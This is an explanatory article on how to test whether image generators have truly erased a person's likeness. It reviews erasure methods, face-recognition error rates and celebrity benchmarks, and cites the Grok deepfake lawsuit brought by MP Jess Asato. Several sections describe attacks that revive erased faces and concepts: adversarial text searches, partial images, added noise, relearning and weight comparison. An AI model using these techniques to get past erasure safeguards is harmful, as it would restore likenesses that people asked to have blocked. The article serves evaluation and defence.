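# How to tell whether a specific person has been erased from an image generator

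## How a person is erased from an image generator and how faces are compared

An image generator is a model that produces pictures from a text prompt, a photograph or a numerical description of a face. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images from the web. If a person's face appears often enough alongside their name, the generator may learn to draw them on request. Erasure is a change to the generator meant to stop it from drawing one such person, called the target person. Researchers also call this identity unlearning, or concept erasure when they use the same methods to block an artistic style or nudity. "Erasure" refers to the aim of the change, so a generator can still draw the target person afterward.

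People whom an image generator has depicted against their will have the most obvious reason to want to be erased from it. From around 11 January 2026, users of X prompted Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, for sexualised images of the British Labour MP Jess Asato, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). Her court filing describes one video that starts from a television interview she had given and shows an assault. Asato sued in the High Court in June. In late July she asked for an order that would make xAI adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" against further images of her (quoted from the filing in Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). The court had not granted the order by 28 October, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised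 Images* (2026). Her claims about Grok's design remain allegations. If the court grants the order, someone will have to check whether the measures work.

The television interview matters for that test because a generator that edits photographs can depict someone even if it has never connected their name with a face. Blocking the name would therefore do little for a person in Asato's position. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* reports that users in the wider Grok scandal of January 2026 likewise needed only ordinary photos that people had posted online.

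Regulators also have an interest in erasure. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, lists this right among those people exercise most often. In June, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that Grok's image tool had been released without proper safeguards and that X Corp. and xAI had violated federal privacy law. The thorough way to erase a person is to remove their pictures from the training data and train a new model, but *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts retraining Stable Diffusion, the open generator used in much of this research, at more than 150,000 GPU hours. Nearly every erasure method is designed to let developers answer an erasure request without retraining.

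### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion and many other generators are diffusion models. During training, an encoder compresses a real image into a smaller array of numbers, z₀, and the software then mixes in random noise, a little at early steps and more at later ones:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is the noise, and ᾱₜ shrinks towards zero as the step number t rises, until almost nothing of the image remains. A neural network learns to predict ε from the noisy array by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the real noise. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes some of it. A decoder turns the cleaned-up array into pixels.

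The prompt guides each of these predictions. A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, and layers called cross-attention feed those vectors into the denoising network. The generator usually predicts the noise twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference. A face becomes identifiable late in the process. Lu and colleagues describe how portraits of Paul Walker and Paul Wesley both begin as a vague outline that could be anyone and become distinct only after a turning point. The same prompt gives a different picture when the starting noise changes, so a single image is weak evidence of what a generator can produce.

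An identity-conditioned generator can draw a person without being given their name. In *Arc2Face*, Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues (2024) replaced one word of a fixed Stable Diffusion prompt with a face embedding, a list of 512 numbers that face recognition software computes from a photograph. They then retrained the text encoder and the denoising network on about 21 million face images of a million people. Given a person's embedding, Arc2Face draws new pictures of that person in varied poses and expressions. Anyone with a photograph of the target person can compute the embedding, and the prompt contains no name for a developer to block.

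### Ways to erase a person

Fine-tuning continues the training with a new goal. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), an early method that many later ones build on, trains the network to respond to the person's name with a prediction close to the one it would make without a prompt, or even further from the person. The name then no longer steers the image towards the person's face.

A closed-form edit gets to new weights in one calculation, without the repeated small updates of training, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. It usually changes the cross-attention matrices, which read the encoded prompt. If W is such a matrix, the edit finds the W′ that minimises

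Σ‖W′e − We*‖² + λ Σ‖W′p − Wp‖²

where e is the encoding of a word to be changed, e* the encoding of its harmless substitute, and p stands for everything the edit should leave alone. The weight λ sets how much the second aim counts against the first. Lu and colleagues add a complication, which is that attention spreads the meaning of a word over its neighbours. They got Stable Diffusion to draw a puppy after swapping the encoding of "puppy" for that of the marker that closes the prompt. Their closed-form step therefore rewrites the words around the name, and a small trained add-on for each person then weakens the name itself. The celebrity benchmark they published alongside the method has since become a common test.

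Other developers change only the text encoder. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) pairs prompts that contain the unwanted concept with prompts that contain a safe stand-in, and trains a second network to tell the two apart from their encodings. At the same time, it changes the encoder until the second network can no longer tell them apart. The whole process takes seconds. The part of the generator that makes the picture keeps the same weights, so it presumably keeps whatever it had learned about the face. Whether this method suppresses the likeness or removes it is a separate question.

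Redirection makes the generator produce a replacement face instead of the target person's. *PIU* (Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues, 2026) retrains Arc2Face so that the target person's embedding produces the face of another, chosen person, while a second training term preserves everyone else's faces. It does not use ESD's "no prompt" goal because Arc2Face still draws a generic face when given no identity, and steering towards that face can damage features unrelated to identity. Several related methods work on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator that can encode a photograph and redraw the face from the code. One of them, GUIDE, moves the code to that of the average face and continues past it in the same direction. *SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate replacement for each erased person, partly out of concern that a standard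 replacement would reveal that someone had been erased. *LEGATO* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) inserts small trainable adapters and freezes the original weights, so anyone with the files could in principle remove the adapters.

Some methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the generator runs. Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, measure how strongly each token of a prompt points to the target person and subtract that component before it affects the image. They intend this for providers that host the generator and say it does not stop users who control the code.

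An output filter leaves the generator unchanged and withholds a picture if a classifier recognises the target person in it. Many services pair it with a list of words forbidden in prompts. Lu and colleagues accept that filters work where users can reach a model only through a company's interface, but note that anyone with the source code can switch them off. Farashah and colleagues are more critical, saying that paraphrased prompts get past filters easily. A tester who sees only the outputs may be unable to tell an altered generator from an unaltered one behind a good filter, since the face fails to appear in both cases.

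### How software compares two faces

A human or, more often, software must then check whether the target person is in the pictures. The software is often a face recogniser.

A face recogniser first detects the face in the picture, then rotates, scales and crops it so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network turns the crop into a list of numbers called an embedding. ArcFace, the recogniser behind Arc2Face, is often used to judge whether faces match. It produces embeddings of 512 numbers, and its training objective pulls embeddings of the same person together and pushes those of different people apart. If the software detects no face, none of the later steps can run. An erasure test may then record the image as "no match", so a generator that produced only the backs of heads would score very well.

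Two embeddings u and v receive a similarity score, normally the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A score of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Scores can also be negative. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues got their best results with replacement faces that scored about 0.2 against the target person, which was close enough to produce a realistic face but still led away from the original.

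Two faces count as a match if their similarity score is above a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 0.4, a pair at 0.45 is a match and a pair at 0.35 is not. Many erasure papers report average scores without applying a threshold. Chen and colleagues report that GUIDE lowers the average to 0.02 for the photograph used in the erasure, but only to 0.23 for other photographs of the same people. Whether 0.23 still counts as the person depends on the threshold, and the average can hide a few pictures that score much higher.

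Face recognition software can be used for verification or identification. Verification checks whether a generated face belongs to person A by comparing it with reference photographs of A. Identification picks the person from a list. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses identification. For each target person, it takes 150 prompts that pair the person with another celebrity and reports how often a celebrity classifier's first choice is the target person, with a lower rate indicating better erasure. The result depends partly on who else is on the list, and the test cannot be run for someone who is not on it, so a claim that a private individual has been erased has to be tested by verification.

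### Two ways to be wrong

A face recogniser can wrongly match pictures of two different people, or fail to match two pictures of the same person. Testers measure both errors on pairs of photographs of people whose identities they already know. The counts below are invented.

| Pairs compared | Match | No match | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same person | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Different people | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

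The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that come out as a match, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that come out as no match, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The two rates have separate denominators, so a single "accuracy" figure can hide a high error rate of either kind. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR. The chance of a false match grows when software compares a face with a list of people instead of just one. With an FMR of 0.1%, 1,000 names, and independent errors, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 63%.

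In an erasure test, a false match makes the erasure look less successful than it is, and a false non-match makes it look more successful. *VisualErase* (2026) erased Taylor Swift from a generator and then attacked the altered generator in three ways. The celebrity classifier still reported her in a few of the resulting pictures. The authors saw nobody recognisable as Swift in them and blamed the classifier, which may well be right. But researchers have every reason to recheck an unwelcome match and much less reason to recheck the hundreds of pictures in which the software found no match, which is where the false non-matches are.

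The size of the effect is easy to work out. If a share p of the pictures really shows the target person, the judge will on average report

p × (1 − FNMR) + (1 − p) × FMR

If 100 out of 1,000 pictures still show the person, the judge reports about 96 matches at the error rates in the table, and nobody would claim that the person had been erased. But those rates come from photographs. Pictures from an altered generator may be stylised, blurred or slightly distorted by the edit, in ways that hinder the software more than they would a friend of the person. If the FNMR on such pictures is 90%, the judge reports only about 11 matches, and a paper could report that the target person's match rate has fallen to 1.1% even though one picture in ten still shows their face.

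## What "can no longer be generated" can mean

A developer who writes that a generator can no longer produce a specific person may mean any of at least five things. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts with the person's name no longer give the likeness. | A prompt with the name that still produces the face |
| 2 | No ordinary text prompt gives the likeness. | A nickname, a job title or a description that produces it |
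| 3 | No input of any kind gives the likeness. | Any input that produces it, including a photograph, an unfinished picture or text that nobody would normally write |
| 4 | Modest retraining does not bring the likeness back. | A short round of further training after which the face returns |
| 5 | The generator is indistinguishable from one that never learned the person. | Any test of the pictures or the weights that tells the two apart |

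If claim 3 is true, so are claims 1 and 2, because a prompt with a name is a text prompt and a text prompt is an input. One counterexample refutes any of the three. Failed attempts to generate the person make a claim more credible but can't prove it, because there is always another input to try. A reader therefore needs to know which inputs the tester used as well as the score. In the ordinary part of their celebrity test, Farashah and colleagues generated 250 pictures for the erased people from five prompt templates, which is evidence for claim 1. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) tested claim 2 in part, with 2,000 images for ten erased celebrities from prompts at eight levels of complexity.

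Claim 5 fits awkwardly with claims 3 and 4. A generator that never learned someone's face can still draw it from a photograph, and further training on a few pictures can teach it the face, so it would fail claims 3 and 4 as the table words them. Both make more sense as comparisons with a control person whom the generator never learned to depict. The target person's likeness should be no easier to get, or to teach, than the control person's.

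### Descriptions, photographs and blocked names

Anne Hathaway is one of the ten celebrities that Farashah and colleagues erased. If a user asks the altered generator for the actress who played Fantine in the 2012 film of *Les Misérables* and Hathaway appears, claim 1 still holds, because the prompt did not name her, but claim 2 is false. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) mention a benchmark, EMMA, that covers such implicit descriptions, although most erasure tests do not.

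A purely physical description is harder to judge. If a user describes the shape of someone's jaw, nose and hair in enough detail, the picture may look like that person even if the generator was never trained on images of them, because the likeness comes from the prompt. A police artist can draw a suspect from a witness's account in the same way. A tester can check for this by describing a few control people at the same length and seeing how often their likenesses appear.

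Claim 3 fails for a generator that accepts photographs. If a user uploads a picture of Jess Asato, the MP who is suing xAI, and asks for a new setting, the generator copies her face from the upload. It could do the same for someone born after its training ended, so the result doesn't show whether the generator learned her face in training. A tester would learn more by generating pictures of Asato and of control people from one photograph each, then comparing the likenesses. If hers were no better than theirs, the generator would probably be relying on the upload.

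That comparison wouldn't help Asato much, because a fake video harms her wherever the face came from. She needs the service to refuse the request, and one way to do that is to recognise her. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a filter usually has to learn what Spider-Man looks like to block him. A filter that protects one private individual would likewise have to store something like her face embedding. A service can avoid this by refusing to make sexualised pictures of any real person, but then it is not erasing anyone in particular.

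The third hard case is a hosted service that rejects prompts containing a person's name but leaves the generator unchanged. Claim 1 is true of the service, since no prompt with the name returns a picture, but false of the generator. A nickname may be enough to refute claim 2, and the block will no longer apply if the company releases the weights. Evaluators should therefore report whether they tested a generator or a service.

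### Suppression and removal

A person's likeness is suppressed if it does not appear under ordinary use, and removed if nothing left in the generator would let anyone recover it. Suppression is enough for claims 1 and 2 to be true, but claim 5 requires removal. Evidence on claims 3 and 4 helps distinguish suppression from removal, as long as the test itself did not supply the likeness.

Bogen and colleagues use "removal" more narrowly, to mean taking particular examples out of the training data so that they cannot influence the model. A developer can do this reliably by deleting the examples and training again. What a model has learned in general about a person or character has no such clear location. They write that most unlearning methods for generative AI therefore aim at suppression, which makes an unwanted output less likely but does not rule it out.

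*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) proposes two models of what happens inside a generator when an erasure method works. In guidance-based avoidance, the method interferes with how the prompt steers the picture, so the generator avoids the concept but may still be able to draw it. In destruction-based removal, the method makes the generator less likely to draw the concept, with or without a prompt.

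Bayes' rule gives a compact way to see the difference. For a picture x and a prompt c,

p(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)

The first factor, p(x), is the probability that the generator would draw the picture without a prompt. The second, p(c | x), measures how well the prompt fits the picture. Avoidance changes the second factor, so that the name "Anne Hathaway" no longer makes pictures of Hathaway more likely. Those pictures are still as probable as before without a prompt, and some other input may produce them. Removal reduces p(x) for every picture of her, so any input is much less likely to produce one.

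The two mechanisms should also produce different substitutes. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues expected a generator that has lost a concept to produce a close neighbour consistently, since the prompt still pushes it towards the same region. They expected more varied substitutes from a generator that avoids the concept. They found fairly consistent substitutes with two methods that lower the concept's probability and more varied ones with ESD. For a person, a lost concept would therefore show up as one recurring replacement face, and avoidance as many different faces. They acknowledge that this sign is unreliable because avoidance can also give consistent results. Some methods are designed to redirect the target person to a single replacement face.

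### How the tests disagreed

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues then tried to bring erased concepts back. They tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three artistic styles, but not on any people. According to their project page, they generated more than 100,000 images.

Two of the methods are versions of ESD. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes other parts of the denoising network. UCE is a closed-form edit, and RECE repeats such an edit to remove what the previous round missed. Gradient ascent trains the generator directly to make the concept less likely. Task Vector first strengthens the concept and then moves the weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for text inputs that bring the concept back and trains the generator to resist them.

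The first four columns of results show how often, in percent, a classifier found the erased concept. The last column shows how often it recognised other concepts that the generator was supposed to keep.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Text input found by search | Unfinished picture | Added noise | Other concepts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
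| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

On ordinary prompts, all seven methods appear to work, and UCE is less than five percentage points behind the best. When the testers used software to search for a text input that would bring the concept back, the rate at which UCE's erased concepts returned rose to 71.2%. A second kind of text search revived concepts erased with RECE only 7.2% of the time, against 58.2% for the first search, so a paper that used only the second search would have made RECE look robust.

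In the "unfinished picture" test, the original generator starts a picture of the concept and the altered generator completes it. STEREO withstood both text searches well, but the concept reappeared in 3.2% of the finished pictures when the original generator had done five of the 50 steps, and in 21.2% when it had done 10. Task Vector did well on this test and on text searches, yet when the testers blanked out part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, the altered generator filled the gap with a recognisable version of the painting.

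Gradient ascent came closest to passing every test, but it also weakened other concepts. The classifier recognised them in only 52.2% of its pictures, compared with 75.0% for UCE. The testers also found individual cases in which extra noise brought back a church that the text searches had failed to recover from generators altered with gradient ascent or STEREO. They conclude that most current methods steer away from a concept without destroying it, and that no single test is enough.

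Some of these results are stronger evidence of memory than others. The classifier's score for the blanked-out pictures is nearly useless, because the classifier looked at the whole image, including the real part around the gap. It found the concept 62% to 69% of the time for every altered generator and 78% of the time for the original. The unfinished pictures have a milder version of the same problem, because they come from a generator that can still produce the concept, and they already contain some of it. The added-noise test gives the altered generator no such hint, but the testers ran it several times and kept the picture that best fitted the concept.

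Faces might behave differently from churches and parachutes. A face becomes identifiable only late in the process, so an early, unfinished portrait probably contains less information about who it shows than an unfinished image of a church does about its subject. If an altered generator completed such a portrait with the right person's face, that would be fairly good evidence that it had retained information about that face.

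### Attacks on erased celebrities

Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared their own method, TEA, with several others, including GLoCE. GLoCE attaches a small module to the generator for each erased person and activates it only when that person seems to be appearing in the picture. On ordinary prompts GLoCE did very well, with a slightly better combined score than TEA. A celebrity classifier recognised the erased people in 5.2% of GLoCE's pictures, against under 1% of TEA's, but GLoCE did less damage to pictures of other celebrities.

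The researchers then gave an attacker full access to each altered generator to search for text that would make it produce the erased celebrities again. Over 50 images per method, the attack succeeded 92% of the time against ESD, 76% against UCE, 38% against GLoCE and 4% against TEA. GLoCE had a better combined score than TEA on ordinary prompts, so choosing between them on that score would have meant picking the method more vulnerable to this attack.

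Fifty images are enough to separate TEA from GLoCE but too few to rank methods with similar scores. AdvUnlearn and DES each scored 6%, one image more than TEA. The rate also depends on the type of attack. With a second set of adversarial prompts and 250 images per method, ESD's rate was only 16%, close to GLoCE's 14%, so a developer could accurately report either 92% or 16% for the same ESD-altered generator.

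Both attacks go through the text encoder, the only part that TEA changes, so resisting them doesn't show whether the rest of the generator can still produce the faces. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restored three celebrities without using text in 46%, 64% and 94% of trials on generators altered with STEREO, where five text-based attacks had all scored 0%. The study did not test TEA, but it shows that a generator can resist text-based attacks and still be able to produce an erased person's face.

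A successful recovery can still be misleading. Xiang and colleagues ran an earlier version of their test on a denoising network with random weights, which had never learned anything, and a celebrity classifier still recognised Taylor Swift in 88% of the results. The test had started from pictures of her and in effect reproduced them. A stricter version, which they used for the three celebrities' results, reduced the figure to 0% on the random network. Without such a control, researchers testing claim 3 may mistake images reproduced from the test's input for evidence that the generator retains the person's likeness.

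Shi and colleagues took a small part of the original generator's internal response to a concept and added it to the altered generator while it was drawing. After a UCE edit to erase cats, this brought them back in 76% of the test pictures, while random signals of the same size brought back none, so the cats did not return merely because the generator was disturbed. As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, this does not show that the altered generator still contained information about cats, because the added signal came from the original generator, which did. The painter Monet's style never returned under any of the six erasure methods they tested, but this does not prove it was removed, since a different signal might have restored it.

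### Relearning

Anyone who has a generator's weights can train it further. Many people do this for harmless reasons, such as teaching it a drawing style or what their dog looks like. Claim 4 is that a modest amount of such training will not enable the generator to depict the target person again.

*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that George and colleagues trained altered generators on other, arbitrary concepts, and erased content returned with every method they examined. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) had already called this "concept resurgence". A user could therefore bring back an erased person without meaning to, or even knowing that anyone had been erased. For example, a generator could pass every test on the day of release, and a hobbyist could later undo the erasure by training it to paint watercolours.

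Farashah and colleagues do not study attackers who change the weights, and they name relearning as future work. TEA's 4% is therefore not evidence for or against claim 4. This is a serious gap for a generator with downloadable weights, because someone could also replace the altered text encoder with the original.

"Modest" needs a number, because any capable generator can learn any face with enough photographs and training. A fair test would fix the amount of training in advance and compare the target person with control people. If the generator learns the target person from 20 photographs as slowly as it learns a stranger from 20, the test shows no remaining knowledge of the target person's face. If the face returns after a tenth of the training, or after training on watercolours alone, the generator had retained some information about it.

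### Comparison with a generator that never learned the person

The natural standard for claim 5 is a second generator trained from scratch without pictures of the target person. Researchers often call this kind of retraining the gold standard of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues keep the phrase in quotation marks because retraining addresses only information that is directly visible in the training data, which may not be enough to keep the person's likeness out of the generator's output.

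The developer also has to decide what to leave out of the training data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. Mickey still got into the training data through people's personal photographs. A celebrity would be just as hard to remove completely, because she may appear in the background of other people's pictures, in paintings, on magazine covers or under a caption that does not mention her. If the developer leaves out too little, the new generator may still learn her face, but leaving out too much will make it differ from the old one in ways unrelated to her.

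A generator trained on a clean dataset can still produce the likeness. It combines what it has learned, and Bogen and colleagues warn that it can produce something close to an example that was not in its training data. For a person, the cause might be a relative or a lookalike in the training data. Claim 5 allows for this, because it requires only that the altered generator produce the likeness no more often than the retrained one. Two retrained generators would also differ if they started from different random weights, so "indistinguishable" has to mean that the altered generator falls within the normal range of variation among retrained generators.

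An altered generator can fail this standard even if it never draws the person. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the weights of altered generators with those of the public originals. They worked out which concepts the developer had erased, and how many, without generating images or knowing the erasure method. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, their software identified the exact set of erased objects in at least 94% of cases for every method and set size they tested, usually in seconds. Their experiments covered objects, styles and explicit content but not people, whom they mention only as a reason for concern.

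If the method also works on names, a developer who erases 30 people and publishes the weights may be publishing a list of those 30 people. Some of them may have asked for erasure because someone was making abusive pictures of them. The finding does not mean that the generator can still draw them, since the method detects traces of the edit rather than of the face. But it refutes claim 5 for those generators, because one that had never learned the concepts would have no edit to detect. Developers who keep their weights private are safe from this particular comparison.

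### How much erasure is enough

There is a good case for asking developers to suppress a person rather than remove them completely. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, calls suppression the more pragmatic choice because complete and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee and attempting it may damage the model. In the image results, the three methods that best resisted the text searches also did the most harm to other concepts, so insisting on removal to protect one person may spoil pictures of many others.

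What a person needs also depends on how others can use the generator. On a hosted service that accepts only text, users cannot retrain the model or alter its internals, so strong evidence for claim 2 and some resistance to hostile prompts may be all the target person needs. Once the weights are public, claim 4 matters much more, because the developer can no longer control what people do with them. On a service that edits photographs, claims about text prompts matter little, as Asato's case shows.

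Bogen and colleagues note that a GDPR request to delete someone's training data may have nothing to do with what the model later produces. Suppression would probably not satisfy a law that requires the removal of particular data, even if the person's face never appeared again. It may be enough under a law that concerns harmful outputs, though it could matter whether the likeness appeared in normal use or only after a determined attack.

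It is also unreasonable to demand proof of claim 5 from everyone. The claim may be impossible to prove without a retrained generator for comparison, and retraining is often too expensive. A developer can still make a weaker claim, worded to fit the evidence. Farashah and colleagues write that TEA "removes the identity" because it still draws a face on ordinary prompts, but not the celebrity's. Their tests with those prompts and with attacks are good evidence that TEA suppresses the ten celebrities when the input is text, but they don't show that the celebrities' faces have been erased from the generator.

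## Celebrity classifiers as judges

Researchers usually check whether they have erased a celebrity by running the generated pictures through a celebrity classifier, software that picks one name from a fixed list of famous people. The most common choice is the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, often used with the MACE benchmark from Lu and colleagues. Farashah and colleagues used both to test TEA in 2026.

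### The MACE benchmark

Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whom the detector identified correctly in more than 99% of portraits made by the unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4. They put 100, including Barack Obama and Emma Stone, in a group to erase and the other 100 in a group to keep. A developer erases 1, 5, 10 or all 100 people in the first group from the generator, then prompts it with names from both groups. The five prompts ask for a portrait, a sketch, an oil painting, an official photo and a picture of the person at a public event. In the largest test, the generator makes 25 pictures of each person, or 2,500 per group.

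The benchmark has three scores. Accuracy on erased people, Accₑ, is the share of their pictures for which the detector's first choice is the person named in the prompt, so lower is better. Accuracy on kept people, Accₛ, is the same share for the other group, and there higher is better. The third score is the harmonic mean of the two successes:

H = 2 / (1/(1 − Accₑ) + 1/Accₛ)

A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a developer cannot get a good score by wrecking the generator or by leaving it alone. These are the results that Lu and colleagues report for 100 erased people:

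| Generator | Erased people recognised (%) | Kept people recognised (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unaltered | 96.48 | 93.88 | 6.79 |
| Simpler variant of MACE | 0.08 | 32.16 | 48.66 |
| MACE | 4.31 | 84.56 | 89.78 |

The simpler variant differs mainly in how it merges the small add-ons for the 100 people. Judged on erasure alone, it would rank first of the three, because the detector recognised almost none of the erased people in the variant's pictures. But the detector also failed to recognise two thirds of the people the variant was supposed to keep.

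The harmonic mean weights both aims equally, but an erased person might not. If the detector recognised erased people in 15.44% of their pictures and kept people in 95.69% of theirs, the score would still be 89.78. Someone who had asked for erasure would much prefer to be recognised in only 4.31% of their pictures.

The scores are also averages over many people. If MACE had failed completely on one person, that person's 25 pictures would raise the average by only one percentage point. An average of 4.31% could mean that most of the 100 people still appear occasionally, or that 96 are almost gone and four are as easy to generate as before. Showing that a specific person, such as Emma Stone, has been erased requires a separate score for that person.

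The score for kept people has a different weakness. MACE takes the names in that group as an input and is designed to preserve them, so 84.56% measures only how well it preserves 100 people on a list it was given. Celebrities who aren't on the list may fare worse.

### The GIPHY detector

GIPHY runs a search engine for GIFs, and its engineers built the detector to label the celebrities in them. According to GIPHY (2019), they collected every celebrity name from the 50,000 most popular searches on its platforms, just over 2,300 in all. They trained the detector on pictures from GIPHY's library and the web. For less famous people, more of these pictures showed somebody else, so the engineers used a second model to group similar faces and kept the large groups, on the assumption that these showed the right person. This helped considerably, but the detector may still be less reliable for the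 less famous people on its list.

MTCNN, an existing program, finds the faces in a picture. GIPHY's own neural network then computes an embedding for each face and predicts a name, with a confidence score.

GIPHY advertised "98% accuracy" for its detector, but the underlying result is 98% precision at 75% coverage, on a test set of almost 1,000 popular celebrities. Precision is the share of the detector's answers that are right. Coverage is normally the share of faces for which it gives an answer, because it withholds low-confidence answers. With 1,000 faces, the detector would name 750 and get 735 right, or 73.5% of all the faces. The 98% leaves out the other 250 faces, but they also affect the score on a benchmark that counts the detector's first choice however low its confidence.

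The detector also scored 96.8% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs. The standard test on this collection is to decide whether two photographs show the same person, which is easier than picking one name out of 2,300. The photographs are also real, whereas an erasure test uses generated pictures, including sketches and oil paintings.

In the same post, GIPHY promised to explain later how it had tested the detector "for different types of bias", but the post gives no results by sex, age or skin colour. If the detector is worse at recognising some groups of people, erasure will look more successful for those groups than it is.

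### What a low score means

A fall from 96.48% to 4.31% is strong evidence that MACE changed the pictures. The detector recognised nearly everyone in the original portraits, so its ordinary mistakes can't explain the drop. Ruling out that explanation is the main advantage of choosing people the detector recognises easily. But the 99% rule only shows that the detector works on the unaltered generator's pictures, not that it works on faces an edit has distorted.

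The benchmark also counts only the detector's top match. Suppose the detector gives a picture a 40% chance of being some other actress and a 38% chance of being Anne Hathaway. The benchmark records a successful erasure, just as it would if Hathaway had ranked last out of 2,300. Many people might still say the picture shows her.

*Unlearn in Context* reports an extreme example of this with objects. An unaltered Stable Diffusion generated photos of a cassette player, and a standard image classifier labeled them. The classifier's first choice was "cassette player" for only 5% of the photos, but that label was among its first five choices for 97%, probably because its list also includes very similar devices, such as tape players. Under the celebrity benchmark's rules, cassette players would seem to be almost erased from this generator, although nobody had tried to erase them.

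The 99% rule excludes celebrities whom the detector already confuses with a lookalike, but a small change to someone's face could still put a lookalike in first place. Celebrity studies could guard against this by also reporting how often the person appears among the detector's first five names, which they could calculate from the same pictures with almost no extra work. *Unlearn in Context* does this for objects. When the researchers used ESD to erase five kinds of object, the success rate was 89.1% if the object only had to be absent from first place, but 75.4% if it had to be absent from the first five.

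The detector also can't recognize most people who might ask for erasure, because its list of names is fixed. Jess Asato is very unlikely to be among the names that GIPHY took from popular searches in 2019. If she isn't, her score will be 0% whether or not anyone has altered the generator.

Benchmark results may not carry over even to people on the list. Stable Diffusion draws the benchmark's 200 celebrities well, and the detector recognizes them well. A minor actor may appear in few training pictures, so the generator may produce only a vague likeness even before erasure. Erasing them could be easier or harder than erasing Obama, and a low score afterwards would mean less if the score was already low before.

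A detector's recognition rate after erasure needs to be compared with its rate before. In *EraseSAE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the GIPHY detector to test the erasure of five public figures, including Donald Trump and Taylor Swift, from two video generators. Recognition fell from 63.4% to 8.0% on one generator and from 67.1% to 19.2% on the other. The 8.0% is only a few percentage points above MACE's 4.31%, but it is about an eighth of the original rate, whereas MACE reduced recognition to less than a twentieth of its original rate.

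The low starting rates are a problem in themselves. Even before the erasure, the detector failed to recognise the person in about a third of cases. Either the generator had drawn the face badly or the detector had missed a good likeness, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. The same doubt applies to every failure after the erasure.

Including a second celebrity in the picture can reduce this doubt, as the prompts in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* do. If the detector recognises the companion, it was at least able to find and name a face in that picture. After GLoCE had erased Bill Clinton, the detector never named him, but it named his companion in 95.33% of the pictures. ESD-u also scored 0% on Clinton, but the detector named the companion in only 14.67% of the pictures (22 of 150). ESD-u had spoiled most of the faces, so its 0% is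 weak evidence that it erased Clinton in particular.

### Pictures without a face

When Farashah and colleagues ran the benchmark, it counted a picture without a detected face as a success, so they also measured how often each altered generator produced a detectable face when prompted with an erased person's name. They did this for one, five and ten erased people, with 250 pictures each time.

| Method | Pictures with a detected face |
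|---|---|
| UCE and GLoCE | Above 98% |
| TEA | At least 96.8% |
| SAFREE | 90.0% to 94.0% |
| DES | 75.2% with ten people erased |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.8% with one person erased, 82.8% with five |
| ESD | 66.0% to 73.6% |

Lu and colleagues noticed in 2024 that ESD produced fewer faces, and that its pictures of erased celebrities often did not look like people.

Suppose an erasure method produces 250 pictures, of which 165 contain a face, and the detector recognises the erased person in 5. The recognition rate is 2.0% of all the pictures, or 3.0% of those with faces. If another method produces 250 pictures that all contain faces, and the detector recognises the person in 6, its rate is 2.4% either way. Since a lower rate is better, the first method ranks higher when the tester counts all the pictures, but lower when the tester counts only those with faces.

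Missing faces explain only part of ESD's success. If an edit removed the face from a third of the pictures and left the rest alone, a recognition rate of 96% would fall to about 64%. For the rate to fall to a few percent, the edit also has to change most of the remaining faces.

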